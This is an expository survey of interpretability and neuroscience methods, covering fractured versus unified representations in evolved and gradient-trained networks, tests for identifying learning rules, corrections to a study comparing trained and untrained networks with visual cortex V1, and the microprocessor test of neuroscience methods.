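Nonlinear functions remove much of this freedom, because most choices of Q now change the outputs. But the outputs stay the same if you swap two units, or double a ReLU unit's incoming weights and halve its outgoing ones. A unit whose output weight is zero, like unit B in the two-pixel network, can also have any tuning. Braun and colleagues trained a ReLU network with 1,024 middle units to recognise handwritten digits, then adjusted it until its activations for 1,024 training images formed a picture of two elephants. Its classifications of the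 training images didn't change.

All of this applies to brains too. In several species, neuroscientists have found that the neural response to a stimulus drifts over time while perception and behaviour seem to stay the same, as one would expect if a brain can move between equivalent solutions. Synapses in brains are noisy, which should favour task-specific solutions, but weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights, can have a similar effect in artificial networks.

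The algebra describes which solutions exist, but it takes an experiment to learn which of them a given kind of training will find. Ideally, the experiment would compare two networks that behave identically but were produced by very different search methods.

### Two networks that draw the same skull

In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025), Kumar, Clune and colleagues took one network of each pair from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. A visitor saw 15 images and picked one or more as parents, which the site mutated and recombined to make the next generation. Visitors could publish their pictures for others to continue from. The site had no overall goal, and people followed whatever looked interesting.

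A small network generates each picture. Its inputs are a pixel's horizontal position x, vertical position y and distance from the centre, plus a constant, and its outputs are that pixel's hue, saturation and brightness. Running the network once for every pixel draws the picture, so the picture shows the network's entire behaviour. A researcher can also draw a picture for any unit by plotting its activation over the same pixels. A language model has far too many possible inputs to be plotted in full like this.

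NEAT, the algorithm behind the site, starts with tiny networks, mutates their weights and occasionally adds a unit or a connection. It also chooses each unit's nonlinear function from a list that includes the sine and the bell-shaped Gaussian.

Evolved connections often skip layers, which makes the networks awkward to train by gradient descent. When Kumar and colleagues put random weights into the skull network's evolved wiring and trained it, all three attempts got stuck. They therefore rewrote the network as an ordinary stack of fully connected layers that computes exactly what the original did. Where an evolved connection skipped layers, they added units that pass the value along.

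Next, they gave the same layered architecture new random weights and trained it for 100,000 steps to reproduce the skull at 256 by 256 pixels. They call this SGD, although every step used all the pixels instead of a small batch. The evolved weights are one possible setting of this architecture, so gradient descent could in principle have found them, but it found different weights that produce the same-looking skull.

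The pictures of the units look very different in the two networks. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists through the later ones. Some units outline the whole skull, and others highlight the eyes, the nose or the mouth. In the gradient-trained network, most units show fine, irregular patterns, and the two sides don't match until the output layer.

Kumar and colleagues also swept single weights, changing one weight gradually and redrawing the picture each time. In the evolved network, changing one weight opens and closes the mouth, and changing another makes the skull wink. The image is still recognisably a skull after most changes. In the gradient-trained network, sweeps smear and distort the image without producing meaningful changes like these. The published examples are a selection, but the full set is online.

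They describe the gradient-trained skull as a fractured entangled representation (FER). It is fractured because the network has separate machinery for the left and right halves, although they are nearly the same shape. It is entangled because changing one part disturbs others that should be independent. The evolved skull is close to the opposite, a unified factored representation (UFR), in which the network represents each regularity once and keeps unrelated ones apart.

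A single unit is enough to make a shape symmetric. Picbreeder's version of the Gaussian is 2e^(−x²) − 1, which is 0.56 both at x = 0.5 and at x = −0.5. If later units receive the horizontal position only through this unit, they have to draw the same thing on both sides, and a change to any later weight alters both sides equally. A network that works from x directly can get every pixel right by fitting each side separately, and then one weight can move one eye. (The real skull is slightly asymmetric, so a little information about left and right must get through.)

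The apple picture shows entanglement better. Changing one weight in the evolved network swings the stem from side to side and does nothing else. In the gradient-trained network, changing weights that affect the apple's size also changes the stem, and the stem's colour shifts with the background's.

### Checks on the skull

Kumar and colleagues tested whether the gradient-trained network is just as orderly as the evolved one, but along directions that mix many units, as the algebra with Q suggests it might be. They first replaced the units in each layer with the principal components of that layer's activity. This made the gradient-trained network's pictures slightly tidier, but nowhere near as orderly as the evolved network's. They then changed weights along random directions instead of one at a time. The evolved network still produced meaningful variations, and the gradient-trained network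 still produced distortions.

The second test supports their case less than it seems to. Even if the gradient-trained network had a few clean directions, a random direction would almost certainly mix them, and the result would look like a distortion. The test does establish that the evolved network is orderly in a way that doesn't depend on finding the right directions, and that the gradient-trained network is not orderly in this way.

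The odd mixture of nonlinear functions might also have affected the results, so Kumar and colleagues repeated the training with networks made only of ReLU units. Skull shapes appeared inside these networks, overlaid with erratic fine patterns that cancel out by the output. Some asymmetry is unavoidable in the first layer, because a ReLU unit there can't respond equally to x and −x unless it ignores x. This doesn't explain asymmetry in later layers. Lazy training also produces large contributions that cancel, and the main networks all used one standard scale for their initial weights. Smaller initial weights might give a cleaner skull.

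### Is gradient descent to blame?

The two skull networks differ in more than the training algorithm. On Picbreeder, people chose the parents, the architecture grew along with the weights, and nobody set out to make a skull. The gradient-trained network had a fixed architecture, dense random starting weights and one exact target. Any of these differences could have caused the fractured representation in the gradient-trained network.

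Kumar and colleagues acknowledge this, and expect that evolution would also produce FER if it were given a fixed target. They cite an older experiment co-authored by one of them. In *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, Woolley and Stanley (2011) reran Picbreeder's algorithm with six of its images as targets, but used a program to favour the candidates closest to the target. They made 20 attempts at each image, each lasting up to 30,000 generations.

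| Target | Successful attempts | Connections in the original | Average connections when re-evolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 14 | 5 | 23.4 |
| Crescent | 11 | 7 | 26.4 |
| Eye | 1 | 16 | 24 |
| Warp | 0 | 12 | – |
| Butterfly | 0 | 75 | – |
| Skull | 0 | 57 | – |

The skull originally took 74 generations to evolve. Its ancestors looked like a crescent, a doughnut and a dish, and a program that selects for resemblance to a skull would discard those. Such a program selects small local improvements instead. Woolley and Stanley argue that each improvement adds a bit of structure for one part of the picture, until the network is a hodgepodge.

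This makes the fixed target a strong candidate for the cause, but a network with too many connections isn't necessarily fractured. The re-evolved networks also ended up with roughly 20 units whichever target they had, and so did the failed ones, so some of the excess may come from the search settings.

The wiring may also matter. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) kept the evolved network's sparse wiring, reset its weights to random values and trained them with Adam, a popular variant of gradient descent. This time the training worked and many of the units were symmetric, though the result was fragile and never matched the original. So gradient descent can get part of the way to UFR if it starts with the right connections.

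They also tried to find good wiring without using evolution. Their method trains a dense network, removes units whose activation patterns nearly duplicate those of others in the same layer, retrains, and repeats. In one case, it cut a network from 5,477 weights to 343, and the remaining units were visibly more regular. To score the results, they changed each weight slightly and asked a vision-language model whether the image still showed, say, a skull. The score is the fraction of weights for which it did. Three standard pruning methods scored zero on all three test images, while theirs scored above zero on each with the same number of weights. The score also peaked at a particular number of layers, which differed between images. Using an AI judge is crude, but less crude than having people look at pictures, which is how most other evidence on FER was gathered.

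The original comparison also used only images produced by evolved networks, so a compact and orderly solution is sure to exist for each one, and evolution has already found it. Using images from other sources would make the comparison fairer. Do and colleagues make the same criticism and tried their method on other pictures. They again found symmetric units and meaningful sweeps, though the results were weaker for scenes with varied backgrounds. Nobody knows what the ideal network for those pictures would look like.

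The skull task also doesn't reward finding the symmetry, because the training data contain every pixel and a network that memorises the two halves separately scores as well as one that uses the symmetry. Kumar and colleagues describe training on pixel error alone, without weight decay. Given what Braun and colleagues proved about small weights in linear networks, a penalty on large weights is a natural thing to try. Kumar and colleagues suggest that regularisation, meaning extra penalties of this kind, might reduce FER, and that a network trained on very many skulls might suddenly unify its representations of the two halves.

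### A penalty for irregular units

Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, set out to get gradient descent to produce UFR directly. (Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley, who worked on the skull paper, are also authors of this one.) Their idea is that an orderly representation should be easy to compress. While the main network learns its task, a second network learns to squeeze its activations through a bottleneck of only a few numbers and then reconstruct them. They call this second network a unified factored organizer, or UFO. The main network minimises:

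task error + λ × the organizer's reconstruction error

The number λ sets the weight of the regularity penalty. It starts at zero and rises, so that the main network can begin to learn its task first. The activations are rescaled before compression, so the main network can't reduce the penalty just by shrinking them all. The organizer learns only from the activations it already reconstructs best. Otherwise it would adapt to the irregular ones, and training would push the main network less to make them more regular.

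On Picbreeder's butterfly, the successful networks had far more symmetric units than ordinary training produced. Results varied with the random start, some networks failed to draw the butterfly properly, and even the successful ones slightly blurred its body. The comparison also relies on pictures of the units instead of weight sweeps. A penalty on hard-to-compress activations was likely to make those pictures regular, so their symmetry is weak evidence that the networks had become unified in the relevant sense.

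In their second experiment, which has a measurable outcome, they trained a small transformer on division modulo 97, where x divided by y is the number z for which y × z leaves remainder x after division by 97. For example, 1 divided by 2 is 49, because 2 × 49 = 98, which leaves remainder 1. The transformer trained on half of the 9,312 possible problems. Networks on this task typically memorise the training half quickly, fail on the other half for a long time and then rather suddenly get it right, which is called grokking.

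With weight decay alone, the median run needed 98,000 steps to reach 99% accuracy on the unseen half. These are the results with an organizer added, also with weight decay, for the two versions that worked on attention (the weights with which a transformer combines information from different positions in its input):

| Organizer | Treating each connection separately | Treating a whole layer at once |
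|---|---|---|
| Learning from the most regular activity | 8,000 | 13,000 |
| Learning from all activity | 38,000 | 41,000 |
| Random and never trained | 1 of 8 runs succeeded | 33,000 |

The best version was about 12 times as fast as weight decay alone. Organizers that worked on the activations of ordinary units gave smaller speedups of two to three times. Without weight decay, the best version was 114 times as fast as an unregularised network, but two of its eight runs never generalised.

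These figures count training steps, and each step takes more computation when a second network is also learning. Sheppard and colleagues also tuned the organizers by trial and error but tested only one strength of weight decay. An organizer that had learned nothing still gave a threefold speed-up in the last column, so part of the benefit comes from forcing activity into a few dimensions. But the organizers that learned only from the most regular activity beat the random ones in every version, which suggests that regular representations help a network generalise.

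The ordinary transformer in this experiment had one fixed objective and no organizer. It took longer to generalise than the improved transformers, but by the time it did, its units had highly regular response patterns too. Gradient descent therefore does not inevitably produce FER. Unlike in the skull experiment, weight decay favoured small weights here, and the researchers held back half of the problems to see when the transformer stopped relying on memory.

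### Language models

Kumar and colleagues suspect that large language models contain many fractured entangled representations (FER). Their evidence is mostly behavioural. GPT-3 correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers but got the total wrong for chickens, ducks and geese, as if it had separate machinery for counting animals. GPT-4 did not make this mistake. In spring 2025, GPT-4o could replace every second number in a list but failed to do the same with a list of words.

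Such failures have other possible explanations, and AI models have changed a great deal since. The skull network shows that a network can behave perfectly and still be fractured inside, so Kumar and colleagues don't count a newer model's correct answers against FER. But if failures count as evidence for FER and successes don't count against it, only studies of networks' internals can refute the hypothesis, not behavioural tests.

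The few studies they cite give some support. A transformer trained on moves in the board game Othello tracked the board with many narrow rules, such as one that applied only when a piece had just been placed on a particular square and two particular neighbouring squares were occupied. Language models also seem to do arithmetic by combining rough heuristics instead of using one general procedure.

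Other internal evidence points the other way. Sheppard and colleagues cite several studies that found smooth, regular structures in language models for counting, colours and the days of the week. They also cite Nick Cammarata's essay *Neural networks are already clean* (2026), published by the interpretability company Goodfire, as suggesting that representations are easier to understand than researchers had thought. They guess that models have unified representations of subjects with plenty of training data and fractured representations of other subjects. This is plausible, but nobody has a reliable way to measure FER in a large model. For small image networks, they mention a 2026 thesis by Kevin Xu that analyses the pictures of the units using measures such as total variation, which adds up how much an image changes between neighbouring pixels.

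A more direct test of whether the distinction matters is to teach a network something new and see what it forgets. Lehman and Stanley's forthcoming *Unified factored representations resist catastrophic forgetting* reports a result of this kind, judging by its title.

### When one concept has several locations

Many of the borrowed methods look for a single unit or direction in activation space that represents something. A fractured network may represent the same thing in several places, each in use only some of the time.

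Suppose the concept is a pixel's distance from the vertical midline of the picture. A unified network has one unit, M, whose activation is this distance, and all later units use M. A fractured network has a ReLU unit, L, that outputs the distance for pixels on the left and zero for pixels on the right, and a unit, R, that does the reverse. Later units apply one set of weights to L and another to R, so the network processes the two halves of the picture separately.

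| Method | Unified network | Fractured network |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe for distance | Reads M, with no error | Adds L and R, with no error |
| Tuning curve from left-hand pixels | M tracks distance | L tracks distance equally well |
| Ablation | Removing M damages both halves | Removing L damages only the left half |
| Sweep of one outgoing weight | Both halves change alike | Only one half changes |

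The probe is perfect in both cases, so its accuracy doesn't reveal the fracture. It also provides a direction for steering, which is to raise L and R together. But in the fractured network, at least one of the two is zero at every pixel. Raising both creates a pattern that never occurs in normal operation, and it activates the part of the network that draws the right side while the network is drawing the left. If this produced a strange picture, a researcher might conclude that the probe had found the wrong concept, even though it had correctly identified a concept that the network stores in two places.

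Entanglement causes the opposite problem. If L also affects the background colour, removing L will damage the colour too, and the researcher may conclude that L has a broader function than it does.

Sheppard and colleagues complain that when interpretability researchers can't make sense of a network, they tend to blame their tools and assume the network's representations are good. FER offers another explanation, that the representations themselves are fractured, but it could easily become an excuse for any method that fails. Sheppard and colleagues concede that nobody can yet tell a fractured representation from a good one that looks unfamiliar.

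Finding FER in gradient-trained networks wouldn't show that these methods work better on brains, either. Kumar and colleagues speculate that people avoid FER by ignoring what they aren't ready to learn and by reorganising what they already know, but their comparison didn't include brains. Each Picbreeder network evolved through a few dozen choices by people who liked symmetric pictures, a preference that didn't guide the evolution of brains. If a brain does use separate machinery for the same concept in different contexts, a probe or a narrow tuning study will be misleading there too.

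Researchers can protect themselves by testing a candidate location outside the context where they found it. In the drawing example, they would remove L and check the right half of the picture as well. In a language model, they could find the units that matter for counting pencils, then test whether the model can still count chickens without them.

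## Can the learning rule be read from a network's activity?

Backpropagation and local learning rules can train networks that do the same task about equally well. If each rule also produces distinctive weights or activity, a method that researchers tuned on one kind of network could give misleading results on the other, or on a brain. Neuroscientists also look for such differences because they would like to know which rule the brain uses. Artificial networks are a good place to start because the people who trained them know which rule they used.

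### Simulated experiments

In *Identifying Learning Rules From Neural Network Observables*, Nayebi, Srivastava and colleagues (2020) trained 1,056 networks, each with one of four learning rules. Two of the rules, SGD with momentum and Adam, use ordinary backpropagation but choose the size of each step differently. The third, feedback alignment, uses fixed random feedback weights, and the fourth, information alignment, trains the feedback weights too. The networks had ten different architectures, and each learned one of four tasks, three with images and one with recorded speech.

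At 21 points during training, the researchers measured each layer's weights, its activations, and how much its outputs changed when its inputs did. They summarized these measurements with statistics such as the mean, median and variance. They then tested whether a classifier could identify the learning rule from one layer's statistics over the course of training.

The best classifier, a random forest (which combines many decision trees), rarely confused one rule with another. It did about equally well with each of the three kinds of measurement. The most useful single statistic was the median weight, and the most useful activation statistic was the overall size of the activations. The classifier also worked well on architectures it had not been trained on.

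Some of this success may come from the training settings. On the same image networks, feedback alignment used a base learning rate of 0.001 and information alignment used 0.125, so a classifier could have distinguished them by learning rate rather than by how errors were sent back through the network. The comparison between SGD with momentum and information alignment is more convincing. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the deeper networks had the same base learning rate and similar accuracy under both rules, and the classifiers still easily told the two rules apart.

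A neuroscientist would have only a small, noisy sample of a brain's neurons. To imitate this, Nayebi and colleagues hid most of the units, added noise and tested whether the classifier could separate the two alignment rules. Activation statistics were the most robust, and a few hundred units, about as many neurons as electrodes commonly record, seemed a good basis for telling the rules apart. Weight statistics became unreliable with fairly little noise. Spreading the recordings over training also helped, because a classifier trained on one third of the learning process did worse on the other two.

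These results apply to networks that are still learning. Recordings from an adult animal that has already learned to see are much weaker evidence of the learning rule. Nayebi and colleagues cite earlier work by some of the same researchers, which found that the average responses of adult macaques' visual neurons to images could not be used to distinguish many kinds of learning rule, even when the architecture was fixed.

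A classifier also needs training examples whose learning rules are known, and nobody has a set of brains like that. Researchers would have to train it on artificial networks and hope that it worked on animals. Even among artificial networks, it did worst when it was trained on tasks with labels and tested on a task without them, or trained on deep networks doing large tasks and tested on shallow ones doing a small task. The training set also left out pure Hebbian learning and trial-and-error rules, which train large networks very slowly or not at all, although a brain might use them.

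### A readout that the experimenter chooses

Portes, Schmid and Murray (2022), in *Distinguishing Learning Rules with Brain Machine Interfaces*, propose a test that needs no labelled examples. In a brain-machine interface, a monkey moves a cursor with the activity of neurons that researchers are recording. The researchers decide how much each neuron counts towards the movement, so they know the output weights exactly. (The MIT team that found opposite signals in the dendrites of mouse neurons used the same trick.)

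The two-pixel network shows why this helps. Its output weights are 1 for unit A and 0.4 for unit B, and its output is too low. One step of backpropagation raises A's activity by 0.55 and B's by 0.22, in the same proportion as the output weights. Trial-and-error learning moves the activities in the same direction on average, because a random change in A affects the output 2.5 times as much as an equal change in B. Feedback alignment, with random feedback weights of 0.3 and −0.5, raises A's activity by 0.165 and lowers B's by 0.275. An experimenter who knew the output weights could tell from the activity alone that the error was being sent back through different weights.

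Portes and colleagues simulated a version of this with recurrent networks, in which units feed back into one another and activity unfolds over time. Each network learned to move a cursor to one of four targets. The researchers then changed the readout, and the network had to learn again, either by supervised learning with imperfect feedback weights or by reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning rule was a version of node perturbation, the trial-and-error rule that songbirds may use.

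To measure what had changed, they fitted a grid of numbers, G, that predicts the activity at each moment from the activity just before, once for the period before learning and once for the period after:

observed change in flow = (G after − G before) × activity

They compared this with the change each rule would produce. The prediction for supervised learning uses the feedback weights, and the one for reinforcement learning uses the known readout. The rule whose predicted change is closer in direction to the actual change is the better guess.

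Experimenters would not know the feedback weights in an animal, so Portes and colleagues estimated them from the first phase of training. They compressed the activity into a few dimensions and worked out how these related to the cursor's position. The estimates were good enough to identify the right rule in many simulations.

The test failed in other cases. It can't distinguish the rules when the feedback weights are close to the readout, so when a network improved its feedback weights as it learned, the test could identify the rule only from the early part of learning. It also failed to identify reinforcement learning when strong signals about the cursor fed back into the network, and it couldn't reliably identify supervised learning when the noise varied in only a few directions.

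The test detects a consistent error in the direction of learning. An animal that ran exact backpropagation would look like a reinforcement learner, because both follow the true gradient on average. Portes and colleagues tested only simulated networks, and they point out that a real animal may be learning in several parts of the brain at once.

### Adding to a synapse or multiplying it

Two brains could send the same errors to the same synapses and still learn differently, because a synapse can respond to an error in more than one way. For positive weights, two of the options are:

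- ordinary gradient descent: new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient
- exponentiated gradient: new weight = old weight × e^(−learning rate × gradient)

Suppose two synapses have strengths of 1 and 0.1, and the learning rate times the gradient is −0.1 for both. Ordinary gradient descent adds 0.1 to each, which gives 1.1 and 0.2. The other rule makes each about 10.5% stronger, which gives 1.105 and 0.1105. Pogodin, Cornford and colleagues (2023), in *Synaptic Weight Distributions Depend on the Geometry of Plasticity*, call the choice between such rules a choice of geometry, because each rule corresponds to a different way of measuring how far the weights have moved. Ordinary gradient descent uses Euclidean (straight-line) distance.

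The sum of many small, roughly independent changes follows a bell curve, so the total change in the weights has this shape under ordinary gradient descent. Under the multiplicative rule, the bell curve appears in the logarithms of the weights, which tends to produce many weak synapses and a few very strong ones. Pogodin and colleagues prove a version of this for linear models with small weight changes, and the shape doesn't depend on the task or the data. A researcher could test which transformation of the weights turns the changes into a bell curve, without knowing the errors.

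The test used ten pretrained image networks, each trained a little further under three geometries. The multiplicative rule was always recognisable. The two additive rules were harder to tell apart, and in four of the ten networks the wrong one fitted slightly better.

Neuroscientists have measured synapses in several brain areas and mostly found log-normal distributions, in which the logarithms of the measurements follow a bell curve. Pogodin and colleagues conclude that the brain doesn't use Euclidean geometry. This is plausible, but measuring the synapses only once gives weak support for it. Their theory covers only small changes, after which the distribution still largely reflects the starting weights, and those may already have been log-normal. Pogodin and colleagues also show that one set of measurements fits either the multiplicative rule or another non-Euclidean rule, depending on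 the starting weights, and they recommend measuring synapses before and after learning.

They also cite better evidence, a 2011 study that followed synapses in the auditory cortex of rodents and found that the synapses changed multiplicatively. The animals weren't learning a particular task, though, so synapses might behave differently during such learning.

### One network, four rules and three people

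Another approach is to train copies of the same network with different learning rules and see which copy ends up most like a brain. Nils Leutenegger did this in *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (2026), using a small image classifier with three convolutional layers, in which each unit receives input from a small patch of the previous layer. The network learned to sort 8,000 tiny pictures into ten categories.

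Leutenegger trained four versions of a network, each with a different learning rule: backpropagation, feedback alignment, predictive coding or spike-timing-dependent plasticity (STDP). A fifth version was left untrained. STDP strengthens a connection when the sending cell fires just before the receiving one and weakens it when the order is reversed. Leutenegger used representational similarity analysis (RSA) to compare each network's first layer with V1, the first visual area of the cortex. The networks were shown 720 photographs of objects that three people had already viewed in an fMRI scanner, which measures blood oxygen as a sign of neural activity.

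The untrained network scored highest, at 0.053 against 0.022 for backpropagation. The scores in the table come from retrained copies, hence the slightly different figure for backpropagation:

| Training | Accuracy on its own task | V1 score, photographs at 224 pixels | V1 score, photographs at 32 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0% | 0.053 | 0.045 |
| STDP | 57.4% | 0.027 | 0.042 |
| Backpropagation | 75.0% | 0.023 | 0.046 |
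| Predictive coding | 56.7% | 0.012 | 0.019 |
| Feedback alignment | 38.8% | 0.009 | 0.015 |

If the middle column were reliable, learning would make an early visual layer less like the brain, and the learning rule would determine how much less. Most of that interpretation has since failed to hold up, and Leutenegger has documented how in unusual detail.

### How the untrained network lost its lead

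A companion paper from May 2026, *Supervised Training Rapidly Degrades Early Visual Cortex Alignment Across Biologically Plausible Learning Rules*, tracked the networks' similarity to V1 during training. After one pass through the pictures, the network trained with backpropagation had lost 90% of its similarity, while the networks trained with predictive coding and STDP had lost 25% and 31%. Leutenegger concluded that local rules preserve brain-like structure.

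In August, Leutenegger withdrew this finding because of a software error. The networks contained batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's activity using its average and spread. During testing, a network should use the values stored during training. The predictive coding and STDP networks instead recalculated them for every batch of test images, which removed the drift that the study was meant to measure. With the error fixed, predictive coding lost more similarity to V1 than backpropagation did, 0.040 compared with 0.031.

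The correction also showed that training had changed the predictive coding network's first layer by only about 2% and its third layer not at all. The network's filters were nearly the same as an untrained network's, yet it scored 0.012 while the untrained network scored 0.053. Leutenegger suspects that the stored normalisation values caused the difference but hasn't tested this. Whatever the cause, the score is poor evidence about predictive coding as a learning rule.

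The next problem was image size. The networks had been trained on pictures 32 pixels wide, but Leutenegger had tested them on photographs 224 pixels wide, as is common. *Evaluation Resolution Confounds Learning-Rule Comparisons in Model–Brain RSA of Early Visual Cortex* (2026) reports that at 32 pixels the untrained network's lead over backpropagation disappeared. More awkwardly, it also reports that average brightness, a single number for each photograph, scored 0.054 against V1, about as much as the best network.

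In November, Leutenegger varied the analysis. The original version used each unit's raw activity, so units with large average activity had more influence on the result. When Leutenegger standardised the units, giving each the same average and spread, the backpropagation-trained network scored 0.011 higher than the untrained one. *Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1 depends on a normalisation convention* (2026), the current version of this follow-up, reports results from 28 distinct ways of doing the comparison. Five clearly favoured the untrained network, nine clearly favoured backpropagation, and the other 14 were inconclusive.

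It also attributes the untrained network's lead to how the original study prepared the brain scans. A scan divides the brain into small blocks called voxels, and some voxels respond more than others to almost any image. Suppose three voxels respond to one photograph with 1, −2 and 1 relative to their usual levels, and to another with −1, 2 and −1. These patterns are opposites, with a correlation of −1. If the usual levels of 10, 5 and 0 are not subtracted, the patterns are 11, 3, 1 and 9, 7, −1, and their correlation is 0.79.

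Because the data had such a shared profile, the comparison depended mostly on how strongly each photograph activated V1 overall. The two networks were about equally good at matching which photographs produced strong responses, but differences in overall strength dominated the untrained network's activity more than the trained network's, and this raised the untrained network's score.

Leutenegger then tested this explanation on a second data set, with eight people and much more reliable measurements. With the standard preparation, none of the 28 analyses clearly favoured the untrained network. Leutenegger had predicted that leaving the shared profile in would restore the untrained network's lead, and it did for all eight people. Removing the differences in overall strength made the lead disappear again.

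This is good evidence about what went wrong, because the prediction could easily have failed. However, one analysis of the original data, based on Euclidean distance, still favours the untrained network, and nobody has found out why. Of the 88 predictions that Leutenegger wrote down in advance, 24 failed. One person also did all of this work, mostly with one small network.

### What is left of the comparison

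An encoding model avoids the problem with the shared profile. It predicts each voxel's response from the network's activations and fits a constant for each voxel, so the voxel's usual level of response makes no difference. By this measure, the network trained by backpropagation did better than the untrained network in both data sets, and for all eight people in the second. In the first data set, it also did better than the networks trained by feedback alignment, predictive coding and STDP.

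Backpropagation, the least biologically plausible rule, produced the best model of V1, but this is weak evidence about how the brain learns. Backpropagation also trained the most accurate network, so the score may reflect how much a network had learned rather than how it learned. With a similar small network and the same set of pictures, Lv and colleagues measured accuracies of 74% for backpropagation, 60% for feedback alignment, 56% for predictive coding and 33% for STDP. Most comparisons of this kind have the same problem. A fair test would compare networks at equal accuracy, as Nayebi and colleagues could do for two of their rules.

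V1 may also be a poor area for this test. In both data sets, a simple model that used only the brightness and contrast of different parts of the image predicted V1 better than any of the networks. In a later visual area that responds to objects, the network trained with backpropagation did better than the untrained network in nearly every analysis, so learning seems to matter there. But the original study couldn't distinguish the four learning rules in that area.

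Random networks are still surprisingly good models of the visual cortex. Leutenegger cites a 2025 study by Anna Truzzi and Rhodri Cusack, who found that sufficiently complex networks with random weights predict responses in early visual areas. The corrections don't refute this. In the more reliable data set, using a four-by-four grid of the image, the untrained network's predictions had a typical correlation of 0.34 with the measured responses, compared with 0.40 for the trained network. The result was similar for networks that learned to play a video game. A reviewer of *Training neural networks from scratch in a videogame leads to brittle brain encoding* pointed out that an untrained network already explained 6 or 7% of the variation in players' brain activity, and that training improved on this only slightly.

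A convolutional network with random weights still applies small filters across the whole image, and its activations depend on brightness and contrast. These properties are enough to make it resemble V1 to some extent without any learning. Comparisons between trained networks and brains therefore need to include an untrained network as a baseline, and any advantage from training has to hold under other reasonable ways of preparing the data.

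## How can the methods be tested, and what happened on a system already understood?

When different ways of preparing brain scans gave opposite answers about which network was more like V1, there was no known right answer to check them against. Researchers can avoid this problem by trying a method on a system that people already understand. The best-known test of this kind, *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017), used a computer chip.

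### The chip and its three behaviours

The chip is the MOS 6502, which ran the Apple I computer and, in a nearly identical version, an Atari games console. Another team had dissolved the chip's casing, photographed the silicon under a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 transistors (tiny electrical switches) connect. With this wiring map, Jonas and Kording could simulate the chip and record every transistor at every moment.

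The chip's behaviours were three games: Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. The simulation was too slow for anyone to play them, so it covered only about the first ten seconds of each.

A student of computer architecture can explain how the chip runs a game. The chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, carries it out and fetches the next. An instruction might add the numbers in two registers, which are small stores inside the chip. The circuit that adds them is made of one-bit adders, which are made of logic gates, each built from a few transistors. Jonas and Kording wanted to see whether the methods of neuroscience would lead to anything like this explanation.

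### What each method found

They started with the wiring map, using an algorithm to sort the transistors around three registers into types by their connections. Some of the types made sense. One contained the transistors that store information from one clock tick to the next, and another controlled the registers' access to a shared set of wires. But physically the chip has only one type of transistor, and the sorting didn't explain what the circuits compute.

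For the lesion study, they forced each transistor on, one at a time, and checked whether the chip could still draw the first frame of each game. For 1,565 transistors this made no difference, and for 1,560 it stopped all three games. Another 200 lesions stopped two games, and 186 stopped only one. (These published counts add up to one more than the number of transistors.)

The transistors do simple jobs, such as part of an addition, that any program might need, so none of them is specific to Donkey Kong, though it would be natural to conclude that some are. Suppose one game adds 3 and 1 when it starts, and another adds 2 and 1. In binary, the first sum is 11 + 01 = 100, which requires carrying a 1, and the second is 10 + 01 = 11, which doesn't. If a fault loses the carry, the first game gets 2 instead of 4 and may crash, while the second runs normally.

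The lesion results were true, since those games did fail when those transistors weren't working normally. It would be a mistake, though, to infer a transistor's function from the game that fails. Jonas and Kording think lesions would have been more informative if the chip had been repeating a single operation, but they point out that neuroscientists can rarely get an animal to do the equivalent.

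To measure tuning, the researchers counted each switch from off to on as a spike and compared each transistor's spike rate with the brightness of the most recently drawn pixel. When the chip ran Space Invaders, a few transistors were strongly tuned to brightness, some with a single smooth peak like the tuning curves in neuroscience textbooks. The paper shows five of these transistors, none of which is directly involved in setting a pixel's brightness. The tuning probably appeared because both the brightness and the chip's activity changed from one stage of the game to the next.

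Correlations between transistors also looked like those in brains. In a sample of 64 transistors, most pairs were almost uncorrelated, yet a model that assumed the transistors were independent badly mispredicted how often many of them switched together. Neuroscientists have found the same pattern in neurons and often hope to learn from it how neurons interact. On the chip, the pattern correctly indicated that the transistors were coordinated, but it did not show that they were carrying out instructions.

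Next, Jonas and Kording averaged the activity within regions of the chip to imitate local field potentials. Each region had its own rhythms, and slow fluctuations were stronger than fast ones in roughly the proportions found in brains. Some neuroscientists take those proportions as a sign that a brain is poised between order and disorder. The chip's rhythms were real but were by-products of its computation, so anyone who modelled the chip as a set of coupled oscillators would misunderstand how it works.

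*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* used the same regional signals to test Granger causality, a method for inferring which regions influence which. Signal X "Granger-causes" signal Y if the past of X and Y together predicts Y better than the past of Y alone. Because this tests only prediction, a falling barometer could Granger-cause rain without causing it. The method correctly indicated that the instruction decoder affects the status bits (which record facts such as whether the last result was zero) and that the registers affect the accumulator, which holds the results of arithmetic. But it also linked two parts of the decoder that work independently, and when the chip ran the game Pitfall, it missed the accumulator's effect on the registers.

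Finally, they compressed the activity of all 3,510 transistors with non-negative matrix factorisation:

activity ≈ W × H

W lists how strongly each transistor belongs to each of a few components, H lists how strong each component is at each moment, and neither contains negative numbers. The analysis used six components, the number that gave the most interpretable results, and compared them with 25 signals known to matter in the chip. Two components followed the two phases of the clock that synchronizes the chip, and another followed the signal that switches between reading and writing memory.

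These signals are real and important, and this was probably the most successful of the analyses. But the clock ticks the same way whatever program is running, so finding it doesn't explain how the chip draws an alien. None of the methods revealed the adders or the cycle of fetching, decoding and carrying out instructions.

The chip had no random initial weights and no training by gradient descent, so neither can explain these failures. If a method gives misleading results on an artificial network for the same reason it did on the chip, such as several behaviours sharing the same parts, the problem isn't specific to artificial networks.

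### Was the chip a fair test?

The neuroscientist's essay *Can a Neuroscientist Understand an LLM?* argues that the chip was a misleading choice. Engineers design computers in separate layers and hide the workings of each layer from the others, so the transistors' designers and the video games' programmers hardly had to think about each other's work. We therefore have little reason to expect a single transistor's activity to correspond to anything on the screen.

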